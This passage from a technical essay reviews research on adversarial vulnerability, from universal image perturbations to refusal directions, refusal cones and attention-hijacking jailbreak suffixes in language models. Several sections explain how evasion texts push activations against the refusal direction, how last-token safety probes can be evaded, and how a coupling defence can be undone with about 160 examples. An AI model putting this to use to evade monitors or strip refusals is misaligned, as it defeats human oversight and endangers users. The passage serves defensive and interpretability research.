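Training VGG-F on images shifted in a few directions to which it was vulnerable reduced the vulnerability but did not remove it. Before this training, a universal perturbation had changed 93.7 percent of labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prepared ten universal perturbations, added one of them to about half of the training images, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. A new perturbation, fitted to the retrained network, changed 76.2 percent of labels. When they repeated the whole procedure on the retrained network, the figure rose to 80.0 percent, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2.

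The curved model could explain this. If almost any vector in a shared subspace is a universal perturbation, there are many of them, and they can point in very different directions. Different universal perturbations for GoogLeNet had cosines of at most 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. A perturbation with a cosine of 0.1 to one seen in training has only 1 percent of its squared length along that direction. Training a network to resist ten directions can therefore leave it vulnerable to the rest of the subspace.

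"A few shared directions" therefore means few compared with the 150,528 input dimensions. The image experiments suggest a subspace with perhaps dozens or hundreds of dimensions, and they give no reason to expect a single special direction.

Later retraining methods seem to have done much better. Sun and colleagues trained networks to correctly classify images that produced unusually low entropy. Across seven networks, the rate at which universal perturbations produced a chosen label fell from 79.4 to 2.8 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2 percentage points. In the same study, retraining with known universal perturbations left that rate at 22.3 percent. TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, reduced it to 2.2 percent but lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points.

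These figures are not directly comparable with the 76.2 percent. Sun and colleagues counted only changes to one chosen label, which are harder to cause than a change to any label. Their main tests also appear to have used perturbations fitted to the original networks rather than the repaired ones. This matters because, as the older experiment shows, a network trained to resist one set of perturbations may still be vulnerable to another.

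### Why training might produce shared directions

Fawzi and colleagues give an artificial example in which a shared direction arises from the training data. Images in one class have a vertical stripe, and images in the other have a horizontal stripe. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by brightness and ignore the stripes. Subtracting slightly more than a from every pixel then changes the label of every vertical-stripe image, because the classifier uses the same cue for all of them.

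*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for two-layer neural networks whose training data fall into weakly correlated clusters. Gradient-based training produces a network that classifies new data well but is vulnerable to small perturbations, even though more robust networks of the same kind exist. One perturbation works across inputs and across trained networks, because it depends only on how the data are distributed.

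But the result depends on details of the network. According to *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), changing the function that each unit applies to its input can make the same kind of training favour robust networks. Ordinary training could therefore plausibly produce shared weak directions, but it need not.

### Newer vision models

The networks in the 2016 and 2017 experiments are old and small by current standards, and today's models differ in architecture and training, but universal perturbations still work on models trained with more recent methods. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested seven models trained on images without labels and one trained on labelled images. Universal perturbations reduced their accuracy by 38 to 50 percent of its original value, and the labelled model was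 among the worst affected. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a single perturbation transfers between independently trained models for medical images, while random noise of the same size has almost no effect.

Evidence about the geometry of newer models is less direct. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained vision transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models, with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. With stronger penalties, the representations effectively used fewer dimensions, their features overlapped more, and the models' weaknesses became more similar. This fits the idea that low-dimensional structure leads to shared vulnerabilities, although the images came from the same small dataset that LeNet was trained on.

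*T-VSS* (2026) examines vision-language models. For each of 50,000 images, the researchers measured how a perturbation shifted the model's features for the original image and 63 randomly altered views of it. The shifts were partly aligned across views. But each perturbation was specific to its image, so the result doesn't establish the alignment between different images that a universal perturbation requires. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) proposes another explanation for the vulnerability of such models, based on directions that a layer's weights almost erase.

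The most detailed recent study of geometry, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), supports a rival account. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli estimated how many dimensions the images that a network confidently assigns to a category fill. The estimate was over 130,000 of the 150,528 available for a standard ResNet-50, and over 135,000 for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They conclude that nearly every image lies close to the region of every category.

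This is compatible with a subspace of only a hundred or so dimensions, because the first number describes a region and the second describes the orientations of its boundary. For example, the region on one side of a flat boundary fills all 150,528 dimensions, yet the boundary has only one normal vector. Salvatore and colleagues' result doesn't explain why the same short step should reach the region from so many different images. None of these newer studies repeats the measurement of normals or curvature across images, so the central evidence for shared directions still comes from the old networks.

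### A flat probe on a curved network

For someone who can change activations directly, a linear probe is the simplest case of the flat model, with a single normal (m = 1). With δ = 0.2, the theorem gives a bound of about 8 times the distance to the boundary, far more than a shift directly opposite to w needs. The restriction to adding or subtracting v doesn't matter here, because someone evading a monitor only wants to cross from harmful to harmless.

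Changing the text is different, because the network lies between the text and the probe. Suppose a small change u in the vectors that enter the network changes the activation by J(x)u, where J(x) is a matrix that depends on the prompt x. The probe's score then changes by

w · J(x)u = (J(x)ᵀw) · u

where the superscript T means that the matrix's rows and columns have been swapped. Seen from the input, the boundary's normal is therefore J(x)ᵀw, which can be different for every prompt even though w is always the same.

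The earlier probe has w = (3, 4). If the network passes the two numbers of prompt A on unchanged, the normal at the input is also (3, 4). If it swaps the two numbers for prompt B, the normal is (4, 3). The cosine between these normals is 0.96, so a change that lowers the score for A will usually lower it for B too. If the network reverses the sign of the first number for prompt C, the normal is (−3, 4), and its cosine with A's normal is only 0.28. Researchers could test whether real prompts resemble A and B or A and C by collecting the vectors J(x)ᵀw for many prompts into a matrix and computing its singular values, as the 2016 experiment did for images.

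The two theorems' bounds on vector length don't carry over to appended text. Both theorems concern a small vector added to an existing input, within a radius where the flat or curved model of the boundary holds. Appended text adds new tokens, possibly many, and can move the activation at the readout position a long way. Those tokens also come from a fixed vocabulary, so even if a suitable vector exists, there may be no text that produces it. Jahed and Alouani found a poor match between artificial shifts and real texts, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

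The comparison with random vectors does carry over to language models, and it may be the most useful part of the image work to borrow. On CaffeNet, the 85 percent fooling rate was informative because random vectors of the same norm reached only 10 percent. A text that evades a last-token probe on 90 percent of requests is evidence of a special direction only if random texts of the same length do much worse. Otherwise, the probe may be failing because the token it uses is too far from the request.

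Monitors may have a dominant label too. A monitor has only two labels, and developers set its threshold mainly to avoid false alarms, so it labels nearly all ordinary text harmless. If it also labels most unusual activations harmless, then "harmless" is the dominant label, and a text could reach it by disrupting the activation in almost any way. Fitted and random texts would then both succeed often, and neither would need a direction that the model itself uses to represent harmlessness.

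The retraining result affects how a repaired probe should be tested. In the image experiments, new perturbations were fitted to VGG-F after it was retrained. Jahed and Alouani's retrained detectors succeeded on unfamiliar texts, but that result is comparable only if those texts were fitted to the retrained detectors. A retrained linear probe still has a direction that leads across its boundary, and retraining can only make it harder to find text that moves the model's activations along that direction.

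## Refusal directions and cones in language models

The image experiments pointed to dozens or hundreds of shared directions. Research on language models started with the simpler claim that one direction controls whether a model refuses a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

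### One direction, added or removed

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded activations at the fixed tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. For each layer and token position, they computed a candidate refusal direction as the difference in means, the harmful average minus the harmless one. They then tested the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind and chose as r the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

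There are two ways to test whether r matters to the model:

adding: h′ = h + r

projecting out: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Adding r at one layer shifts a harmless request's activation by the average difference between the two groups. Projecting out r removes the part of the activation along r. The team did this at every layer and token. For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 2), then r̂ · h = 3.4 and the result is (0.96, −0.72), which is perpendicular to r̂.

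The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but answered many of them when r was projected out. Adding r made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly affected other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and comes close to topics that models refuse, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

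Arditi and colleagues also measured how an adversarial suffix changes a model's activations along the refusal direction r. An adversarial suffix is text, usually meaningless to a human reader, that gets a model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. They took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the cosine similarity between the activation and r was high for the instructions alone and with random suffixes, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix.

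The image work suggests this control, and the result counts against the idea that any appended text would have the same effect. The team traced part of the effect to eight attention heads, the units within an attention module that each move information between tokens. These eight contributed most to r on harmful instructions. They normally attended to the instruction, but with the adversarial suffix they attended mostly to the suffix. This suggests that the suffix brings different instructions to a similar internal state, more than it shifts each of them by the same amount. However, the analysis covers only one suffix and one small model.

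### Ten thousand texts per model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made similar measurements on a much larger scale. They studied Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model they produced 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful questions, and tried every suffix on the 99 questions it had not been fitted to, giving 990,000 question-suffix pairs per model. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65 percent of a sample of 2,000 answers.

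They described each pair with three numbers. Let h₀ be the activation for the question alone, h₁ the activation with the suffix, and r the refusal direction:

refusal connectivity = h₀ · r

suffix push = h₀ · r − h₁ · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of h₁ − h₀ at right angles to r

Suppose r = (3, 4), h₀ = (3, 2) and h₁ = (5, −2). The connectivity is 17 and the push is 17 − 7 = 10. The change from h₀ to h₁ is (2, −4), which moves 2 units against r and 4 units at right angles to it, so the orthogonal shift is 4. For a probe with weight vector r, the margin falls by the push divided by the length of r, here 10 / 5 = 2.

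A suffix fitted to one question works hardly any better on questions with a similar meaning than on others. Ball and colleagues measured similarity both with the model's own activations and with a separate model for comparing sentences, then used it to predict success in a logistic regression. The regression allowed some questions to be easier and some suffixes stronger than others. Similarity accounted for between 0.0 and 4.8 percent of the variance (marginal R²).

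The three geometric features did much better. The coefficients below are per standard deviation of each feature, so their sizes are comparable. A positive coefficient means the suffix is more likely to succeed when the feature is larger. The joint regression also included products of the features, most of which had small effects.

| Ball and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
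| Connectivity, alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Connectivity, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Marginal R², joint | 0.688 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.194 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

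With the other features at their averages, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen (e^3.05) and about 3 on Llama 3.2. Push has the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where connectivity has a larger one. Vicuna's questions also varied most in connectivity, and it answered some of them without any suffix. A regression can't show that push causes the harmful answer, but Arditi and colleagues' interventions make that likely.

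The orthogonal shift looks important on its own but much less important in the joint regression, where its sign differs between models. Suffixes that move the activation far against r probably also move it far in other directions, so part of the shift's apparent effect came from the push against r. But the orthogonal shift is a single length measured across thousands of dimensions. If a suffix also pushed against a second refusal direction at right angles to r, the shift would combine that push with movement that has no effect on refusal, so a small coefficient doesn't rule out further refusal directions.

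The connectivity rows give another hint about whether questions get a common push or reach a common destination, since a question's starting position should matter only after a common push. In the single-feature regression, higher connectivity clearly predicts less success only on Vicuna, so the other three models look more like cases of a common destination. But with only 100 questions, this regression could easily miss a moderate effect, and it predicts the model's answer, not a probe's reading. The joint coefficients can't separate the two accounts, because with the push held fixed, a question that starts further along r also ends further along it.

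Ball and colleagues also plotted the cosine similarity with r across layers for the three most and three least successful suffixes on each model. The most successful suffixes lowered it a lot, while the least successful barely lowered it.

### From a direction to a cone

A difference in means yields one vector per layer and position, so it can't show whether other directions would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions by adjusting a vector step by step until it met two conditions. Adding more of the vector had to make refusal steadily more likely, and projecting it out had to make the model answer harmful requests it had refused, without changing its answers to harmless ones.

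They then searched for whole sets of such vectors. A concept cone of N dimensions consists of all the vectors

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ zero or positive and at least one above zero

where b₁ to b_N have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, so it includes (3, 4) but not (−3, 4). The cone excludes negative multiples because moving against one of the b vectors would weaken refusal, whereas every direction in the cone should strengthen it.

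Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone and tested each direction separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they studied, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in the cone became less effective, especially in small models. They suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

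A model can have a cone of directions that control refusal even if its refusal depends on a single direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever u · h exceeds a threshold, where h is its activation and u = (0.71, 0.71). Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or any positive mixture of them to h raises u · h, so these vectors form a two-dimensional cone around u. In a five-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges equally close to u, each edge has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with u, so the edges would control refusal less well than the middle. Consistent with this, Wollschläger and colleagues observed that the edges of their cones tended to degrade first.

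They also argue for separate mechanisms using a stricter condition than orthogonality. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered. Orthogonality doesn't guarantee this. Projecting out a direction leaves the activation's component along any orthogonal direction unchanged within that layer, but later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation. When the team found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, removing either one reduced the presence of the other in later layers.

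Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still controlled refusal far better than random vectors, although each additional one was weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together led to more harmful answers, and removing four had a greater effect than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This suggests that the independent directions contribute differently to refusal. It doesn't show that the model reads them separately, because removing more components would also lower u · h further in the single-readout example.

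Wollschläger and colleagues found input texts that greatly reduced the presence of one of the independent directions in the activations, so changing such a direction doesn't always require editing the activations directly. However, they fitted all the directions to the same example answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) uses a different, much faster method and also reports a multi-dimensional refusal subspace in newer reasoning models (Qwen 3). How the subspaces found by different methods relate to each other is still an open question.

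### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models of about seven to nine billion parameters. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals of impossible or unclear requests formed another.

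Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. The test set had 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse 88 to 100 percent of the first group and 85 to 100 percent of the second. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For example, some led to refusals emphasizing that the model is not human, while others led to short expressions of confusion.

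The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because at these strengths the models refused nearly everything. Joad and colleagues report that weaker steering produced the same trade-off between the two groups, though more gradually for some categories. In one clear exception, the direction for incomplete requests left both of Qwen's refusal rates at about 50 percent, where they had started.

Projecting the directions out showed larger differences between them. On Gemma, removing any single category's direction got the model to answer at most 14.1 percent of the harmful prompts it had refused. The range was 14.1 to 39.1 percent on Llama 3 and 0.9 to 73.5 percent on Qwen. But removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories got Gemma to answer 81.1 percent, Llama 3 69.5 percent and Qwen 87.1 percent.

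A part shared by all the directions would explain why adding and removing them give such different results. Suppose each direction is the sum of this shared part and a part specific to its category, with all of these parts orthogonal to each other. If any two directions have a cosine of 0.5, each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the shared part. Adding any of them then pushes the activation substantially along the shared part, and a strong enough push leads to refusal. But projecting one direction out of an activation that lies along the shared part leaves half of the activation's component along that part. Averaging 11 such directions mostly cancels the specific parts and raises the cosine with the shared part to 0.96, so projecting out the average leaves only about 8 percent of that component. Some pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal, so the real geometry is less regular than this.

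Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked features by how much more often each one was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small group of features ranked highly across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few and matched particular styles or topics.

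Even so, the refusal direction does not control every kind of refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals by a model instructed to refuse everything. They tested whether adding or removing subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions controlled each kind. For harmful requests, one dimension was enough, and further dimensions added little. Different methods of choosing that dimension gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, as expected if refusal directions form a cone.

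Even five dimensions were not enough for instructed refusals. Removing them had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B and damaged Qwen2.5-3B's writing. Removing the direction for harmful requests also did little to stop instructed refusals. Arditi and colleagues had cautioned that their direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. If it simply represented the decision to refuse, removing it should have stopped both kinds of refusal. But Wang and colleagues tested only these two models.

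### A defence that assumes shared geometry

If evasive texts rely on a small shared subspace, changing that subspace should stop many of them at once, including ones the defender has never seen. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence based on this idea. The researchers trained a small add-on to a model so that the pattern of similarities among the model's activations for different prompts no longer matched the pattern in a second, fixed model. Other terms in the training objective moved harmful prompts towards a refusal direction and kept harmless behaviour stable. Training used 30 harmful prompts and no adversarial texts.

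The defence worked well against texts fitted to other models. Across five defended models, at most 1.1 percent of these texts succeeded, and on Mistral the rate fell from about 36 to 1 percent. When texts fitted to one prompt on Mistral were tried on unrelated prompts, their success rate fell from 51.3 to 1.8 percent. Before training, this success rate had varied little with the prompt a text was fitted to, and Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that the texts exploit a common direction.

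Their own tests cast doubt on whether removing a shared geometry stopped the attacks. When they left out the term that separates the two models' representations, transferred attacks on Mistral still fell to 0 percent, though refusals of harmless requests rose by 32.4 percentage points. The term also barely changed the representations of prompts with adversarial texts attached. On a scale where 1 means two models arrange the prompts identically, similarity to the fixed model was 0.353 with the term and 0.358 without it. For plain harmful prompts, the term reduced the similarity from 0.576 to 0.277.

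The link between similar representations and transfer is also inconsistent. Among models from the same family, pairs with more similar representations shared more weaknesses, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34. If all models shared a common geometry, it should have been positive.

The results show that training on a few harmful prompts can protect against many texts. Protection also partly carried over to new attacks fitted to the defended models, a test that the retrained image networks failed. Success rates fell in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model. But attacks that changed the input vectors directly still succeeded 40 to 88 percent of the time on the two largest models, and on Llama 3 the success rate of an attack that reworded the request fell only from 50 to 42 percent. So if there is a shared weakness, it doesn't explain every way of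 getting a harmful answer.

### Controlling refusal and detecting harm

Five dimensions are still very few out of several thousand. In a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, a random vector has about 1.4 percent of its length along any one direction and about 3 percent within a five-dimensional subspace. A random disturbance would therefore have to be very large to suppress refusal, which fits the weak effect of random suffixes on Qwen. The hypothesis of a few shared directions fits the evidence on refusal well, and replacing one direction with a small cone hardly weakens it.

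Universal evasion inputs, however, evade probes, and a probe may not read the direction that controls refusal. Some detectors do read it, such as a defence described in *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) that scores text by its component along the refusal direction r and sets the threshold two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Text that pushes activations against r lowers that score by definition. Most probes instead learn their weights from examples labelled harmful or harmless, and models may represent harmfulness along a separate direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in late layers.

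Evidence from other behaviours also suggests that the best direction for control is not always the best for detection. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fitted probes by difference in means and by logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations in unfamiliar data, while difference in means was better at changing how the model judged a text. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the pattern reversed. The best layers could also differ. For example, high-stakes situations were easiest to detect at layer 20, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. Bajwa and Poesio did not test harmfulness or refusal.

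The difference in means and a linear probe give different directions because a good probe gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot within each group. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ by 2 on average in each of two numbers, and the standard deviation within each group is 3 for the first number and 1 for the second. The difference in means points along (1, 1). If the two numbers are uncorrelated and normally distributed within each group, the best linear probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights in the ratio 1 to 9. The cosine between the two directions is 0.78.

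Moving an activation 5 units against the difference in means would then lower this probe's margin by 3.9. But the margin also depends on movement at right angles to that direction, and an orthogonal shift of 6.25 units could cancel the drop or double it, depending on the shift's direction. Orthogonal shifts, which had only a secondary influence on Ball and colleagues' models, could therefore determine whether a text evades a probe.

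## The case that the harm signal survives but is not read

According to the second hypothesis, the harm signal survives an evasion text, but the probe misses it by reading the wrong direction or token. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models handle encoded requests, points out that intact and degraded signals call for opposite remedies. Developers need a better way of reading the signal if it is intact, but more or better safety training if the text has degraded it. Refusal rates can't show whether the signal is intact.

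### Harmfulness and refusal at neighbouring tokens

A few fixed template tokens come between the user's instruction and the model's reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when these tokens are missing, which suggested that refusal forms there. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last template token.

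Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't show whether an activation encodes harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They checked whether the activations for these exceptions were closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or the cluster of answered harmless ones. At the last instruction token, the exceptions were closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness, while at the last template token they were closer to the cluster that matched the model's response. The team also tested nearby tokens, but the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of exception were grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

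The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. This low cosine alone doesn't establish that the two directions represent separate concepts, because a model could encode the same information along different directions at different tokens, just as it can at different layers. Adding either direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so that result doesn't distinguish them either.

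In another test, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No".

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, since a direction that only triggered refusals would not produce that word. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No" is both the right answer for a harmless request and a typical word of refusal. Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request also produced "No", so the direction seems to promote refusal words, and the test can't show whether it also changes the model's judgement.

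Attempts to extend the steering test have had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that adding a harm direction reversed 33 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23 percent at first but none in a later run that included a random-direction control of matched length.

The separation between harmfulness and refusal also appears in newer models. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson measured a gap of 5.01 standard deviations between harmful and harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, which corresponds to an AUC above 99.9 percent if both groups follow bell curves. That direction had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a cosine below 0.1 at every layer between the harmfulness direction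 and the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal.

Yet when Reblitz-Richardson computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at GPT-OSS's instruction token, their cosine similarity was 0.977, partly because the two sets of examples overlapped. The separation between the directions therefore largely reflects the different token positions at which they are measured. A developer who trains a probe on harmful and harmless requests may measure harmfulness at one token and refusal a few tokens later, because the two labels nearly coincide in ordinary training data.

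### Disguised requests

Zhao and colleagues found that disguising harmful requests to get past refusal generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of disguise. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On persuasively worded requests that had got past Qwen 2, Latent Guard was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify harmful text. Further training that made models accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

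The results in *HARC* are less favourable to the second hypothesis. *HARC* measures the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of disguise, using directions computed from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Asking the model to play a persona lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high, as the hypothesis predicts. Rewording the request left the refusal signal high but lowered the harmfulness signal below that of ordinary harmless prompts. Presenting the request as code lowered both signals to about the harmless level. A probe that measured harmfulness at the last instruction token would therefore have missed two of the three disguises. *HARC* did not test appended suffixes.

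The harmfulness signal returned once the model started to answer. At the reply token where the signal peaked for each kind of request, it was about as high in replies to the persona and reworded requests as in other harmful answers, and moderately high in replies to the code requests. The signal's return is useful for monitoring replies but is weak evidence that a judgement of the request had survived, because the reply is itself harmful text and the model could be recognising the harm for the first time.

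In all five model families tested (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma), harmfulness and refusal have different directions during the reply, and each concept's direction in the reply is at least somewhat similar to its direction in the prompt. The separation within the prompt, which matters most for a monitor that acts before the model answers, is less consistent. *HARC* describes it as clearest in Llama and Gemma and weakest in Mistral and Qwen, although it also reports cosines of only 0.05 to 0.17 between the two directions across most of Qwen's layers.

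### Tying the two signals together

If models answer disguised requests because they fail to act on an intact harm signal, then linking that signal to refusal should help. *HARC* tests this with a training method that adds a penalty for each harmful prompt:

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is the cosine between the activation at a template token and the refusal direction. If a persona prompt has p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, the harm term adds 0 to the penalty and the refusal term adds 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, any positive value of either cosine adds to the penalty. The method applies the same rule to the start of the reply. It also trains the model to refuse explicitly and keeps its answers to harmless prompts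 close to the original model's.

The table compares the original models with versions trained on the same data, either to refuse in the usual way or with the coupling penalty. Attack success is averaged over four methods of disguising requests, one of which presents them as code. The over-refusal test uses harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| *HARC* (percent) | Original | Refusal training | Coupling |
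|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | 43.0 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: success of code requests | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: general ability | 66.8 | 64.7 | 67.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: attack success | 63.2 | 25.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: success of code requests | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: over-refusal | 9.1 | 33.9 | 2.6 |
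| Qwen 2.5 7B: general ability | 71.4 | 63.0 | 71.7 |

Ordinary refusal training achieved most of the reduction in attack success but made the models refuse many more harmless prompts. Coupling reduced attack success further and also reduced over-refusal. This result fits an intact harmfulness signal but doesn't establish one, because the penalty raises both signals directly and could have worked even if the harmfulness signal had been weak.

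Coupling reduced the success rate of code requests only slightly on these two models. The activations for those requests had almost no component along either direction, and coupling cannot link a harm signal to refusal when the prompt contains no such signal. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, however, the success rate of code requests fell from 68.8 to 24.2 percent. Someone who can retrain the model can also easily undo the protection, since doing so took only about 160 harmful examples. *HARC* does not test the method against attackers who know about the coupling.

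### What reaches the last token

A probe can also miss an intact harm signal by reading the wrong token. The last template token's activation contains information about the request only because attention moved it there. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) measured how much of the information at that token comes from the request and how much from an adversarial suffix.

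The output of an attention module at token j is a sum of contributions from that token and all earlier ones:

y = c(1→j) + c(2→j) + … + c(j→j)

Each contribution c(i→j) is a sum over the module's attention heads. Each head multiplies token i's activation by a matrix and by an attention weight between 0 and 1. A head's weights sum to 1 over all tokens, so more weight on a suffix leaves less for the request.

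For a group of tokens T, such as the request or the suffix, let c(T) be the sum of its contributions to the last template token. Its dominance score is

dominance(T) = c(T) · y / (y · y)

The dominance scores of all the groups add up to 1. Suppose the request contributes (−1, 2), the suffix (4, 1) and the remaining tokens (0, 1). The total is y = (3, 4), and y · y = 25. The request's dominance is (−3 + 8) / 25 = 0.2, the suffix's is (12 + 4) / 25 = 0.64, and the remaining tokens' is 4 / 25 = 0.16.

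Ben-Tov and colleagues studied 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each fitted to a single harmful request. Most worked on more than 2 percent of 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent. When the researchers blocked attention to the suffix from the template tokens, the last few tokens before the answer, previously successful attacks failed consistently. Blocking attention to the suffix from other later tokens made them fail only occasionally. So the suffixes depend on their influence over the template tokens, which are also the ones that a last-token probe reads.

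In the upper half of the layers, these suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the last token as other appended text did, including random words, unrelated facts and instructions about style. In one example, the request's own contribution began to fade after about layer 7 and nearly vanished. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between success and dominance was 0.55 at layer 20 (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), with similar values at layers 18 to 21 and no clear relationship in the first and last layers. That correlation leaves most of the difference between suffixes unexplained, but the relationship also held among attempts that the model refused, so dominance isn't merely a by-product of success.

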